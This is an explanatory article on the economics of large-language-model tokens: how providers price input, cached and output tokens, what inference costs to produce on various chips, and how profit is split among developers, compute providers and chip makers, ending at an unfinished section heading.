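# How AI tokens are priced, whether inference is subsidised, and who in the AI industry keeps the profit

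## What is sold when a company sells AI tokens?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text. The companies that develop the most capable models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, earn most of their money by selling the use of them, which they measure in tokens, or short pieces of text. A customer may pay for each token, pay a fixed monthly fee, or pay nothing, but someone always has to pay for the computers that process the tokens. Model developers rent most of these computers from other companies, which buy the chips from still others, so several companies share a customer's payment. People disagree about how they share it and whether it covers the cost, partly because they use words such as cost, margin and subsidy in different senses.

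### One question to a chatbot

Before a model can process a text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the rule of thumb that a token is about four characters, and 100 tokens are about 75 English words. Common words tend to have their own token, while rare words tend to be split into several. For example, in John D. Cook's *The difference between tokens and words* (2025), "trumpet" is one token and "flugelhorn" is four. Different models split the same text differently, so their prices per million tokens are not strictly prices for the same amount of text.

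A developer trains a model by running very large amounts of data through it to set its parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Inference is running the finished model to answer a request. Both need compute, which the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as the hardware, software and infrastructure for developing and running AI systems. A developer trains a given model once but pays for inference with every request.

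OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for programmers, shows the usage record of one sample request. The input was 75 tokens, or about 56 words by the rule of thumb. The output was 1,186 tokens, of which 1,024 were reasoning tokens, text that the model generates on the way to its answer. OpenAI bills this text as output but does not show it to the customer. The visible answer was the remaining 162 tokens. In October 2026, Google charged $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for its Gemini 4 Argon model. At those prices, the request would cost 1.2 cents. Hidden reasoning would account for 85% of that, and the input for about 1%.

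The amount of reasoning varies from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands, according to OpenAI's guide. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining inference cost*, calculates the effect at the same Gemini prices. A 2,000-token prompt with a 500-token answer costs about 0.9 cents, and adding 10,000 tokens of reasoning raises the cost to roughly 11 cents. OpenRouter is a marketplace where programmers reach many models through one interface. According to its documentation, *Reasoning Tokens*, most models return their reasoning to the user, but it counts as output there too.

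Suppose the customer asks a follow-up question of 50 tokens. The model needs the earlier exchange to make sense of it, so the input also includes the 75 tokens of the previous question and the 162 of its answer, for a total of 287. In a long conversation, nearly all the input is repeated text. The same holds for an agent, a program that uses a model to work through a task in many steps, such as reading files and running tests. Developers can store the results of processing recent text, and they bill the reused part, called cached input, at a discount.

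A customer who buys tokens is buying computing work by one particular model. Du (2026) points out in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that a buyer can neither store nor resell a token, because inference uses it up. Since tokens cannot change hands the way an e-book or a software licence can, there is no second-hand market to undercut the seller. Sellers cannot stockpile tokens either, so computing time left unused overnight cannot be sold in the morning.

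Some developers publish a model's parameters, or weights, so anyone with suitable machines can download and run it. These models are called open-weight, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI both release them. The licence may still carry conditions. According to the trade news site Forkast, Meta's Llama models require a separate licence for a service with more than 700 million monthly users. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the parameters of their leading models, so customers have to buy access from the developer or from a cloud platform that sells on its behalf.

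### The companies between the customer and the chip

A law firm might pay Spellbook for software for reviewing contracts. Spellbook pays a model developer for tokens, the developer pays a compute provider to use its machines, and the compute provider buys chips. The investment firm Vontobel describes much the same sequence in *Open vs. closed models* (2026).

| Kind of company | What it sells | Examples |
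|---|---|---|
| Application company | Software built around a model | Spellbook |
| Model developer | Use of models it trained | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Inference provider | Tokens from models that others trained, mostly open-weight ones | Fireworks |
| Compute provider | Time on machines in its data centres | Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure |
| Chip maker | The processors in those machines | Nvidia, AMD |

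Many payments skip a step. A ChatGPT subscriber pays OpenAI, which is both the application company and the model developer. An application company can also buy Kimi K3 tokens from Fireworks instead of paying a developer, and Moonshot, which trained the model, may then receive little or nothing.

The word "chain" is a simplification. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to map relationships among about 9,700 organisations. It describes a network, since one organisation often fills several roles and some links run in a circle. In circular financing, for example, company A invests in B, B in C, and C in A. The map leaves out private deals, which public documents do not cover.

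Google occupies more of the steps than almost any other company. It designs its own AI chips, runs data centres and rents them out, trains the Gemini models, and builds Gemini into Search and its office software. It has also invested in its rival Anthropic and is one of Anthropic's biggest suppliers of compute, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra that draws on Anthropic's filings for its planned stock-market listing. Anthropic has committed to spend at least about $121 billion on hosting by Google. Google's cloud platform offers Anthropic's Claude models beside Gemini. When a business chooses Claude there, Google may lose a sale of Gemini tokens but still gain from hosting Anthropic and owning shares in it. Because a company like Google works at several steps, knowing which step is profitable is not enough to tell which company keeps the profit.

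Anthropic also competes with application companies that buy from it. Sacra reports that Spellbook moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic released a legal product.

### Metered, flat-rate and free use

Under metered pricing, the customer pays for each token. The customer's own software usually sends requests and receives answers through an application programming interface (API). The developer charges different rates for input, cached input and output. Application companies mostly buy tokens this way, and a large business may spend millions. According to Sacra, Anthropic took 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 from metered use and 21% from subscriptions.

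A flat-rate plan costs the same each month and limits use. Anthropic's Claude Pro costs $20 a month and its Max plans cost $100 or $200, with limits that rise with the price. The subscriber buys permission to use the model up to those limits and doesn't need to think about tokens. The developer does, because a subscriber who asks a thousand questions brings in the same revenue as one who asks a single question but costs more to serve. Some business plans combine a flat rate with token charges. Anthropic's self-service enterprise plan, for example, starts at $20 per seat and charges for tokens on top.

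The developer bears the cost of inference for free users. It may hope that some of them will subscribe, or it may show them ads, as OpenAI has begun to test in the free version of ChatGPT and in its cheaper Go plan. It can also spend less on them by limiting which models they can use. Rijo reports that in October 2026 Google restricted free Gemini accounts to its Flash-Lite model and kept the more expensive models for paying customers.

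Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, classes metered use and subscriptions as "selling access", separate from advertising, fees for completed work, licences, and royalties or ownership stakes in products that AI helped create. The distinction is useful because in the other cases a developer still pays for every token its models process, but its income depends on something else, such as whether a drug reaches the market.

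### Gross margin and operating profit

Suppose a model developer sells 20 trillion tokens in a year at an average price of $5 per million. All figures in these accounts are invented.

| | $ million | $ per million tokens sold |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 5.00 |
| Direct cost of serving customers (mainly rented compute for inference) | −40 | −2.00 |
| **Gross profit** | **60** | **3.00** |
| Research and training | −55 | −2.75 |
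| Sales and administration | −20 | −1.00 |
| **Operating loss** | **−15** | **−0.75** |
| Interest on debt | −5 | −0.25 |
| **Net loss** | **−20** | **−1.00** |

The gross margin is gross profit as a share of revenue, here 60%. Operating profit is what remains of gross profit after subtracting research, salaries and other operating costs. It is calculated before interest and taxes (Fortune, 2026). This developer has a healthy gross margin but an operating loss in the same year.

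The $55 million for research and training is a fixed cost because answering one more question does not change it. The part already spent on a finished model is a sunk cost because the developer cannot get it back. Du puts the cost of training a single model at between $1 million and $400 million. The marginal cost, which is the cost of producing one more unit, is about $2 per million tokens in this example if the developer has to rent another machine. If it has idle machines, the extra tokens cost much less because the rent is due anyway. Marginal cost therefore depends on utilisation, the share of a machine's capacity that does paid work.

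If sales double while the price, the direct cost per token, research spending and overheads stay the same, revenue is $200 million, direct costs are $80 million, and the developer makes an operating profit of $45 million. But if it can keep its customers only by training a better model, and this doubles research spending to $110 million, it loses $10 million. Vontobel calls training a one-time expense, which is true of any single model but misleading for a company that has to keep training new ones. Much of the argument about whether developers can become profitable is about whether research spending will level off as sales grow or rise with them.

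People can use these same accounts and still disagree about whether tokens are "subsidised", because they may count different costs. The company charges $5 per million tokens, which is well above the $2 it costs to serve them but below the $5.75 it costs when research, sales and administration are included.

Gross margin also depends on which costs a company counts as direct. If $10 million of the $40 million goes on free users, and the developer books it as a sales expense, arguing that free use attracts subscribers, its gross margin rises from 60% to 70% but its operating loss does not change. Outsiders can also misjudge gross margin when they divide a company's revenue by its total spending on compute. Sacra puts this ratio at 1.72 for Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026, but warns that it does not establish a gross margin, because the spending covers more than serving customers. In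 the invented accounts, if $40 million of the research budget is rented compute, total compute comes to $80 million. An outsider who treated all of it as the cost of serving customers would infer a margin of 20% instead of 60%.

### Creating value and capturing it

A technology creates value when people are better off for having it, and a company captures value when it keeps part of that benefit as profit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that contract software saves the law firm $100 of a lawyer's time on each contract and that the firm pays $20 per contract for it. The application company pays $8 of this to a model developer for tokens, the developer pays $6 to a compute provider, and the compute provider spends $3 on chips. The firm is $80 better off. The application company has $12 left, and the compute provider and the chip maker have $3 each. The developer, whose model the software depends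 on, has $2, out of which it must pay for training. The firm's $80 is the largest share, but Vontobel notes that users' gains do not appear on any income statement.

The split of profit depends mainly on how easily each party could go elsewhere. If ten developers offer equally good models, the application company can play them off against one another, and the price of tokens will fall towards the cost of producing them. If only one compute provider has machines free, it can raise the rent. Peterson, drawing on the economist David Teece, adds that the profit from an invention may go to whoever controls the other things needed to bring it to market, such as factories or distribution networks. A developer whose model helps to find a successful drug might earn only the token fees, while the company that can run the trials and sell the drug takes the rest, unless the developer has negotiated royalties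 or a share in the business.

A high price is therefore weak evidence that the seller is keeping the profit. If the developer in the example raises its price from $8 to $12 because machines are scarce and its rent has risen from $6 to $11, it keeps $1 instead of $2.

Growing revenue is also weak evidence of profit. Anthropic's annualised revenue, a recent month's sales projected over a full year, rose from above $5 billion in August 2025 to $14 billion by February 2026. Yet Peterson reports that in 2025 its operating losses exceeded $8 billion on nearly $4.6 billion of revenue. Differences in bookkeeping can make companies' revenues hard to compare. When a customer spends $10 on tokens through a cloud platform that keeps $2, one developer may report $10 of revenue and a $2 expense while another reports $8 of revenue, though their profit is the same. Peterson notes that developers seem to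 differ in this way, and that the public figures do not allow a consistent correction.

A company that sells tokens may also be unable to cut its costs when customers leave. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) describes how Anthropic has committed billions of dollars to its compute suppliers, while its customers can leave at any time. Most of those commitments resemble take-or-pay contracts, under which the buyer owes the money whether or not it uses the machines. If demand fell, the developer's revenue would fall but its compute bill would not, and the compute providers would keep collecting for as long as the developer could pay.

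## What does it cost to produce a token?

The cost of a token is the hourly cost of the machine that produces it, divided by the number of tokens the machine produces in that hour:

*Cost per million tokens = hourly cost of the machine ÷ (millions of tokens per hour at full load × utilisation)*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a server costs $24 an hour to rent and produces 20,000 output tokens a second at full capacity. That is 72 million tokens an hour, at about $0.33 per million. If customers use only 40% of its capacity, it produces 28.8 million tokens an hour, and the cost rises to about $0.83 per million.

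Most published estimates leave out utilisation. According to *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026), they usually divide the number of tokens by the machine's theoretical maximum speed, which assumes that it always runs at full capacity. Of the more than 15 public cost calculators in its survey, over 90% take only the model name and the number of tokens as inputs.

### Rents and speeds in 2026

Many AI companies use Nvidia's H100 chip. In October 2026, smaller cloud companies rented it out for $2.74 an hour in actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Amazon Web Services listed prepaid servers with eight H100s at $47.76 an hour, or $5.97 a chip, according to an October 2026 update to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025). Owning the chip is cheaper for a company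 that can keep it busy. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates in *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* that an H100 costs a very large cloud company $1.17 an hour.

For the number of tokens, *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a model small enough to run on a single H100. At an assumed rent of $4 an hour, the cheapest setup cost $0.063 per million output tokens, which implies about 17,600 tokens a second. Putting that speed and the October prices into the formula gives these costs per million output tokens:

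| Hourly cost of one H100 | At full load | At 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| $1.17 (a very large cloud company owns it) | $0.018 | $0.046 |
| $2.74 (rented, transaction price) | $0.043 | $0.108 |
| $3.53 (rented, median advertised price) | $0.056 | $0.139 |
| $5.97 (rented from Amazon, prepaid) | $0.094 | $0.235 |

The most expensive token in the table costs nearly 13 times as much as the cheapest, although both use the same chip and model. The figures include only the cost of the chip, and the test ran offline, with no users waiting for answers.

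Large models cost more to run than small ones. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) calculates costs for DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters. It spreads the purchase price of the machines over two years of continuous use and adds the cost of electricity. Running the model on a 96-chip cluster costs $252 an hour and produces 963 million tokens in that time, or $0.26 per million tokens. Running it on a single eight-chip server costs about $21 per million.

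A newer chip can cost more per hour and still produce cheaper tokens. SemiAnalysis estimates that a chip in Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a system that links 72 chips, costs $1.86 an hour, about 60% more than an H100. At the lowest of the three speeds SemiAnalysis compares, running DeepSeek-R1 costs $0.082 per million tokens on the GB200 and $0.59 on the H100. Renters pay more for this advantage. In November 2026, the median advertised rent was $5.45 an hour for the newest group of chips and $1.60 for the generation that includes the H100, according to Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*.

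### Why writing costs more than reading

A model processes a token by combining it with its parameters, which takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter. The chip must first load the parameters from its memory into its processor. The time a token takes therefore depends on how fast the chip calculates and on its memory bandwidth, which is how fast it can load data.

A model with 8 billion parameters of two bytes each takes up 16 gigabytes. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025), a study from the research group Epoch AI, gives the H100's peak speeds as 1,000 trillion operations a second and 3.3 trillion bytes a second. At those speeds, loading all the parameters once takes 4.8 milliseconds, about 300 times as long as the arithmetic for one token, which takes 0.016 milliseconds.

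When a user sends a 2,000-token prompt, the chip has all the text from the start, so it can load the parameters once and apply them to every token. Loading takes 4.8 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 32 milliseconds, so the arithmetic limits the speed.

The model writes its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For a 500-token answer, the chip must load the parameters 500 times. That takes 2.4 seconds, while the arithmetic takes 8 milliseconds. Memory bandwidth therefore limits the speed, and the processor is idle more than 99% of the time.

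Serving many users together narrows this gap but doesn't close it. For a model with 70 billion parameters, Erdil estimates that writing output uses about 17% of the chip's arithmetic capacity in a practical setup, while reading input probably uses 50% or more. An input token should therefore cost about a third as much as an output token.

### Serving many users at once

The chip has to load the parameters for each output token, but it can use the same load to write one token for each of many users, whose requests together are called a batch. A single user of the 8-billion-parameter model would get at most 206 tokens a second, which at a rent of $2 an hour would cost $2.69 per million. With 300 users, loading the parameters still takes 4.8 milliseconds, and the arithmetic for all 300 tokens takes about as long. If the chip does both at the same time, each user still gets about 206 tokens a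 second, and the cost falls below one cent per million.

For this simple case, Erdil derives an ideal batch size of *pC* ÷ 2*M*, where each parameter takes up *p* bytes and the chip performs *C* operations and loads *M* bytes a second. In a larger batch, arithmetic takes longer than loading, so each additional user slows everyone down without making tokens cheaper.

In practice, users slow one another down well before that point, because the chip also has to load a separate record of each user's conversation. McDougall and Sankaralingam (2026), in *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens*, estimate how long it takes to write one token for each of *n* users whose inputs are *x* tokens long:

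*Time per round = d + en + fnx*

The constants *d*, *e* and *f* depend on the chip. The constant *d* is the part of a round's time that doesn't depend on the number of users, such as the time to load the parameters. The other terms grow with the number of users and the length of their inputs. With *n* users, each waits for the whole round but accounts for only 1/*n* of its cost, or *d*/*n* + *e* + *fx*. Adding users shrinks only *d*/*n*, so each new user saves less while everyone's wait keeps growing. The formula closely fits delays on H100 and newer B200 chips for batches of up to 64 users.

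In the test behind the table of rents, from *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a million output tokens cost $7.96 when requests ran one at a time and $0.063 with continuous batching, in which a new request joins the batch as soon as another finishes. Memory limits the size of the batch. An H100 running Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters, has room for 119 conversations of 2,048 tokens but only seven of 32,768 tokens. Long conversations therefore mean smaller batches, which raise the cost of each token.

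Batching matters even more for mixture-of-experts models like DeepSeek-R1, which divide most of their parameters into groups, or experts, and use only a few of them for each token. This saves arithmetic, but in a small batch the chip may load an expert for only one or two tokens, so it takes far more users to keep the processor busy. This helps explain the gap between $0.26 and $21. The single server can handle only about 16 users at a usable speed, and produces about 270 tokens a second. The cluster has 12 times as many chips and produces almost 1,000 times as many tokens. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* points out that national clouds and companies running models on their own premises also want large models, but have far too few users to reach the lower cost.

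### What caching saves

As a model reads a text, it computes a set of numbers for each token, which it uses again whenever it writes a later token. The chip keeps these numbers in memory, in what engineers call the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for every token of the answer. Each conversation has its own cache, which takes up memory and slows down large batches.

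If the developer keeps this record after the answer is finished, the tokens in it become the cached input of the next request. For the 287-token follow-up question described earlier, the chip then processes only the 50 new tokens. The saving grows with the length of the conversation. If an agent works in 20 steps and each step adds 5,000 tokens to its input, the chip processes 1.05 million input tokens over the whole task without caching, compared with 100,000 with it.

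Caching also changes what an average cost per token means. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs* compares two workloads for the open-weight model Qwen3.5 on the same AMD chip. Requests with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens cost $0.051 per million tokens, counting input and output together. Replays of real coding sessions, where most of the input is cached, cost $0.006 per million. The coding sessions still aren't cheap to serve, because they use so many tokens.

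The chip still has to store the cache and load it for every token it generates. Erdil estimates the cost for Mistral Large 2, whose cache takes up about 360 kilobytes per token. After 100,000 tokens of conversation, the cache takes up 36 gigabytes, nearly half the memory of an H100. At a rent of $2 an hour, loading it alone costs about $6 per million output tokens. Batching does not spread this cost across users, because each conversation has its own cache. DeepSeek-V3 compresses its cache to about 60 kilobytes per token, which makes long conversations roughly six times cheaper when the user can accept slow answers.

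### The trade-off between speed and cost

Erdil combines these limits in a mathematical model of what inference costs at each speed. It covers arithmetic, memory bandwidth and the network between chips, which matters because large models run on several chips at once. The network is limited both by how much data it can carry and by how long even a tiny message takes. The chips have to exchange partial results about four times in each layer of a language model, and each exchange takes at least 6.8 microseconds. With 80 layers, that adds more than two milliseconds to each round, before any loading or arithmetic.

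For a given language model and chip, Erdil tries different batch sizes, numbers of chips and ways of dividing the work among them to find the fastest speed one user can get at each cost per token. These speeds form a curve on which a provider cannot serve users faster without spending more per token. Large batches are at the cheap, slow end of the curve, and small batches are at the fast, expensive end.

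Each added chip shortens the loading time but lengthens the time chips spend exchanging data, so beyond a certain number of chips the answers arrive more slowly. On H100s, Erdil finds a top speed of 189 tokens a second for Llama 3 70B, on 24 chips, and 215 for DeepSeek-V3, on 14. Without network delays, a provider could keep quadrupling the speed by doubling the cost per token.

Providers rarely have a reason to run at top speed. To estimate which point on the curve they would choose, Erdil assumes that a token's value to customers rises as a power of the speed at which it is generated. An exponent of about three matches the speeds and prices on the market, but the estimates below use four. They also assume short conversations and a rent of $2 an hour for each H100.

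| Language model | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million tokens | Chips | Users in a batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 107 | $0.27 | 7 | 136 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 61 | $1.31 | 8 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 116 | $1.10 | 54 | 247 |

Better software can improve the trade-off between cost and speed. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together. Erdil finds that if the large model accepts 80% of the drafted tokens, Llama 3 70B generates tokens 66% faster at the same cost, and Llama 3.1 405B twice as fast. Providers can also round a model's parameters to save memory. Going from 16 bits per parameter to 4 cuts the estimated cost of Llama 3 70B from $0.70 to $0.23 per million tokens and raises its speed from 83 to 122 tokens a second.

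A simpler version of Erdil's calculation came within a factor of two of the speeds and prices that the inference provider Fireworks offered for two Llama models. The full version initially failed a test because the leading provider served Llama 3 70B faster than the curve allowed. Erdil concluded that the provider must be using speculative decoding or something similar, and adding it to the calculation resolved the conflict. This explanation is plausible, but it means outsiders need to know which software a company uses before they can estimate its costs. The curves also assume enough requests to fill every batch, so they give the cost at full load.

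### What measurements show

Researchers at the medical software company Winning Health measured the same trade-off in October 2025. Zhuang, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, ran 2,993 medical requests through several models on two Nvidia A800 chips. They put the cost of each chip at about $0.79 an hour, mostly for depreciation over three years. Their results for one model, WiNGPT-2.7, show how the cost changes with the number of requests it handles at once:

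| Requests at once | Cost of the whole test | Tokens per second for each request |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | $0.61 | 31.0 |
| 32 | $0.25 | 19.9 |
| 64 | $0.19 | 12.8 |
| 128 | $0.17 | 7.2 |

Going from 8 requests to 32 cuts the cost by more than half. Going from 64 to 128 cuts it by only a tenth but slows each answer by 44%. The researchers therefore look for the cheapest setting that still starts answering within a second and writes at least 20 tokens a second. Their "production frontier" plots each model's score on the medical test against its cost. WiNGPT-3.5 had the best score, 76.2, and cost $0.34. WiNGPT-3.0, which writes out long reasoning, scored 69.6 and cost $3.47. Most of that cost difference would not show up in the cost per token, because WiNGPT-3.0 produced more than four times as many output tokens.

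SemiAnalysis measures much larger models on newer machines. *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* replays coding sessions on two Nvidia systems, the B300 and the larger GB300 NVL72. At 70 tokens a second for each user, the GB300 serves about 530 users at once and costs $0.009 per million tokens. At 151 tokens a second, roughly double the speed, it serves about one user and costs $0.179, about 20 times as much. The B300 costs more than the GB300 at the lower speed, at $0.037, but less at the higher speed, at $0.121. The comparison is rough because SemiAnalysis counts only some of the chips in setups that read and write on separate chips.

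Nvidia's next system, Vera Rubin, costs more per hour than its GB200 but less per token. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, estimate that it costs $3.57 per chip-hour, against $1.84 for the GB200. Using the compute provider CoreWeave's results from a pre-production machine running DeepSeek-R1, they find that its tokens are about 1.5 times cheaper than the GB200's at speeds up to 100 tokens a second. They are about three times cheaper at 200 to 250 tokens a second, and the GB200 cannot reach 300.

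NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* reports a much larger cost advantage over the GB300, up to 35 times, for coding sessions with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An "up to" figure comes from the speed at which the gap is widest. In the DeepSeek-R1 results, Ibarra and colleagues found the widest gap with the GB300 at 300 tokens a second, a speed the older system could barely reach. A company that sells slower tokens would save much less.

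### Costs outside the formula

Companies cannot simply choose the utilisation in the formula, because customers want answers straight away and demand varies over the day. If demand in the busiest hour is 2.5 times the average, a company that rents enough machines for that hour will use only 40% of their capacity overall. It can fill some of the quiet hours with work that customers are willing to wait for. Zhuang and colleagues assume 100% utilisation for the A800 chips. At 70%, each useful hour would cost $1.13 instead of $0.79.

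Their hourly cost also excludes the rest of the server, the network and the staff. The staff cost per server depends heavily on scale. A team of engineers that costs $5 million a year would more than triple the cost of running ten servers at $24 an hour each, but would add about 2% to the cost of running a thousand.

Failed requests use machine time too. If a tenth of requests crash halfway and the company has to rerun them, it pays for work it cannot sell. A request can also finish normally but give a wrong answer, so *Inference for Reasoning Models* also divides the total cost by the number of successful answers. Suppose one model costs 1 cent per attempt and is right half the time, while another costs 1.5 cents and is right 90% of the time. The first costs 2 cents per correct answer and the second about 1.7, if users can tell when an answer is wrong.

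The formula also leaves out the fixed cost of training the model. If training costs $100 million and the model produces 100 trillion tokens before a better one replaces it, training adds $1 to the cost of each million tokens. If it produces ten times as many, training adds 10 cents. The developer has to set its prices before it knows how many tokens it will sell.

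## How are token prices set?

A developer that sells metered access publishes a price list with a separate rate for each model and kind of token. The table gives standard rates in dollars per million tokens in November 2026, from Anthropic's *Pricing*, OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3*. The rates for Gemini 4 Argon, from Google Cloud, took effect on December 1.

| Developer | Model | New input | Cached input | Output |
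|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 5.5 (small) | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5.5 (middle) | 2.00 | 0.10 | 10.00 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 (large) | 4.00 | 0.20 | 20.00 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 (largest) | 8.00 | 0.20 | 40.00 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Luna (small) | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol (middle) | 2.00 | 0.10 | 10.00 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra (large) | 8.00 | 0.40 | 40.00 |
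| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | 4.00 | 0.20 | 20.00 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.3 | 1.25 | 0.15 | 4.25 |

Anthropic and OpenAI also charge customers to store text for reuse. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price for five minutes of storage and twice the input price for an hour. OpenAI charges 1.25 times the input price for 30 minutes and 2.5 times for 12 hours.

The price of output is five times that of new input for every OpenAI, Anthropic and Google model in the table, and 3.4 times for Meta's. Erdil calculates that output costs the provider about three times as much as new input. That cost ratio must vary with the size of the model and the length of the conversation, so a constant price ratio of five looks more like a convention than a reflection of costs.

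OpenAI and Anthropic also charge the same input and output rates as each other for their small, middle and top models. Their previous top models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, both cost $10 for input and $50 for output. Two companies with different models and suppliers are unlikely to have identical costs, so at least one probably sets its prices by looking at the other's.

Anthropic's newer models split the same text into about 30% more tokens than its older ones did, so a page of text costs more at the same price per token. Long prompts can also cost more per token. Anthropic charges standard rates for prompts of up to a million tokens on its larger models, but multiplies all of Haiku 5.5's rates by five when a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens. In September 2026, OpenAI doubled the input price of its GPT-6 models for long prompts and raised the output price by half.

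### The bill for one agent task

Take the agent from the discussion of caching, which works in 20 steps and adds 5,000 tokens to its input at each one. Suppose that it runs on Claude Opus 5.5 and writes 1,000 tokens per step, including reasoning. If the customer pays to store each step's new input for five minutes, the bill is:

| | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input, including storage | 100,000 | $5.00 | $0.50 |
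| Cached input | 950,000 | $0.20 | $0.19 |
| Output | 20,000 | $20.00 | $0.40 |
| **Total** | **1,070,000** | | **$1.09** |

Cached input makes up 89% of the tokens and 17% of the bill. Without caching, the customer would pay $4 per million tokens for all the input, and the task would cost $4.60. Repeated text would account for $3.80 of that, or 83%.

Cached input makes up a larger share of the bill in longer tasks, because each step resends all the earlier text. If the agent takes 100 steps, the new input and the output cost five times as much as before, but the cached input costs 26 times as much. Cached input is then $4.95 of a $9.45 bill, or 52%.

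These figures assume that no pause lasts longer than five minutes. If the agent waits ten minutes for someone to approve its last step, the stored text expires and Anthropic charges the full $5 per million for all 100,000 tokens again, which adds 46 cents to the bill. Storing everything for an hour would add 30 cents to the whole task, so it saves money if the customer expects at least one long pause near the end.

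With the same number of tokens, the task would cost $1.99 on Claude Fable 5.2 and $2.18 on GPT-6.2 Astra. The two models' prices differ only for cached input. The task would cost about 55 cents on Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.2 Sol, and about 3 cents on Haiku 5.5. A 21st step on Haiku would push the prompt over 100,000 tokens and cost a third as much as the first 20 steps together. A weaker model may also need more steps or fail at the task, which would reduce the savings.

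Tools can add charges beyond those for tokens. Anthropic charges $10 per 1,000 web searches, so an agent that searched once per step would add 20 cents to the bill, slightly more than the cached input cost on Opus. If the agent runs on Anthropic's machines, the customer also pays 8 cents for each hour it is active.

### Paying more for speed and less for waiting

OpenAI sells the same model at several speeds. In November 2026, a million output tokens from GPT-6.2 Astra cost:

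| Service | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|
| Ultrafast | $120 ($240 from March 2027) |
| Fast | $80 |
| Standard | $40 |
| Answer within 2 hours | $28 |
| Answer within 8 hours | $24 |
| Batch | $20 |

Input prices change in the same proportions. Anthropic has a similar but smaller range of pricing options. It charges half price for batch processing, in which a customer submits many requests at once and collects the answers later, and double for a fast mode that generates text up to 2.5 times as quickly.

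Part of the price difference reflects cost, because requests from customers willing to wait can fill quiet hours, while each machine serves fewer users when it answers faster. But outsiders can't tell whether a doubled price covers the extra cost of faster answers, because speeding up a service costs more the closer it already runs to its machines' top speed.

Discounts for slower responses suit work whose requests do not depend on each other, such as sorting a million customer reviews. They suit agents badly, because if each step of a 20-step task had to wait up to two hours for an answer, the task could take 40 hours. Anthropic does not offer its batch discount for agents it hosts, because they work interactively.

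Customers also pay extra to choose where the model runs. Anthropic charges 10% more to keep processing in the United States, and OpenAI charges 10% more for regional processing of its recent models.

### Discounts for large commitments

Large customers can negotiate discounts. Anthropic sets volume discounts case by case, and OpenAI's enterprise rates are subject to the discounts in each customer's agreement. Neither company publishes the size of its discounts. The consultancy Addepto estimates in *LLM pricing models compared* that customers who commit to spending more than $1 million to $5 million a year can get 30% to 40% off, or more. At 30% to 40% off, the $1.09 task would cost 65 to 76 cents, but the estimate is a rough guide at best.

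A customer's commitment is worth money to the developer because it offsets some of the risk of the developer's own fixed commitments to compute suppliers.

A list price can also overstate what ordinary customers pay. Until November 30, 2026, Google returned half of customers' spending on Gemini 4 Argon as credits, which brought the price down to $2 for input and $10 for output. The sample request cost 1.2 cents in October with the credits and now costs 2.4 cents without them.

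### Lower prices in exchange for data

Meta sells Muse Spark 1.3 at two prices. The standard rate is $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, and Meta does not use the customer's data to improve its products. Customers who allow that use pay $0.10 and $0.20, which is 92% less for input and 95% less for output. Cached input falls from $0.15 to $0.002. In *Models*, its documentation for the previous version, Meta says that both prices buy the same model and that it may train future models on the cheaper tier's prompts and answers.

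The 20-step task would cost about 35 cents at the standard rate and 1.6 cents at the "contributor" rate. In effect, the customer sells Meta a transcript of roughly 75,000 words for 34 cents. That price overstates what Meta gives up, because some contributors would never have paid the standard rate. Meta presents the cheaper tier as a way to build prototypes and run experiments. It is also less convenient for large businesses because it is limited to 100 requests a minute, against 3,000 on the standard tier, according to LiteLLM's *Day 0 support*.

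In *The ads model reimagines AI APIs*, the investor Tunguz compares the arrangement to advertising, where people get a service in exchange for their data, and describes Meta as the only developer to offer so explicit a trade. OpenAI and Google provide smaller precedents. In September 2026 OpenAI charged half price for customised versions of an older model, o4-mini, if the customer shared data, though it was already closing that service to new users. Google uses data from the free tier of its programming interface, but not the paid tier, to improve its products.

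Even Meta's standard rate is low, partly because of competition. *Meta Sparks A Price War*, a July 2026 article, quotes Mark Zuckerberg as saying that other labs' pricing "is very extreme and has very high margins". The article adds that Meta can cover the costs of its models with advertising revenue, unlike developers that depend on selling tokens and subscriptions.

### Why sellers offer a menu

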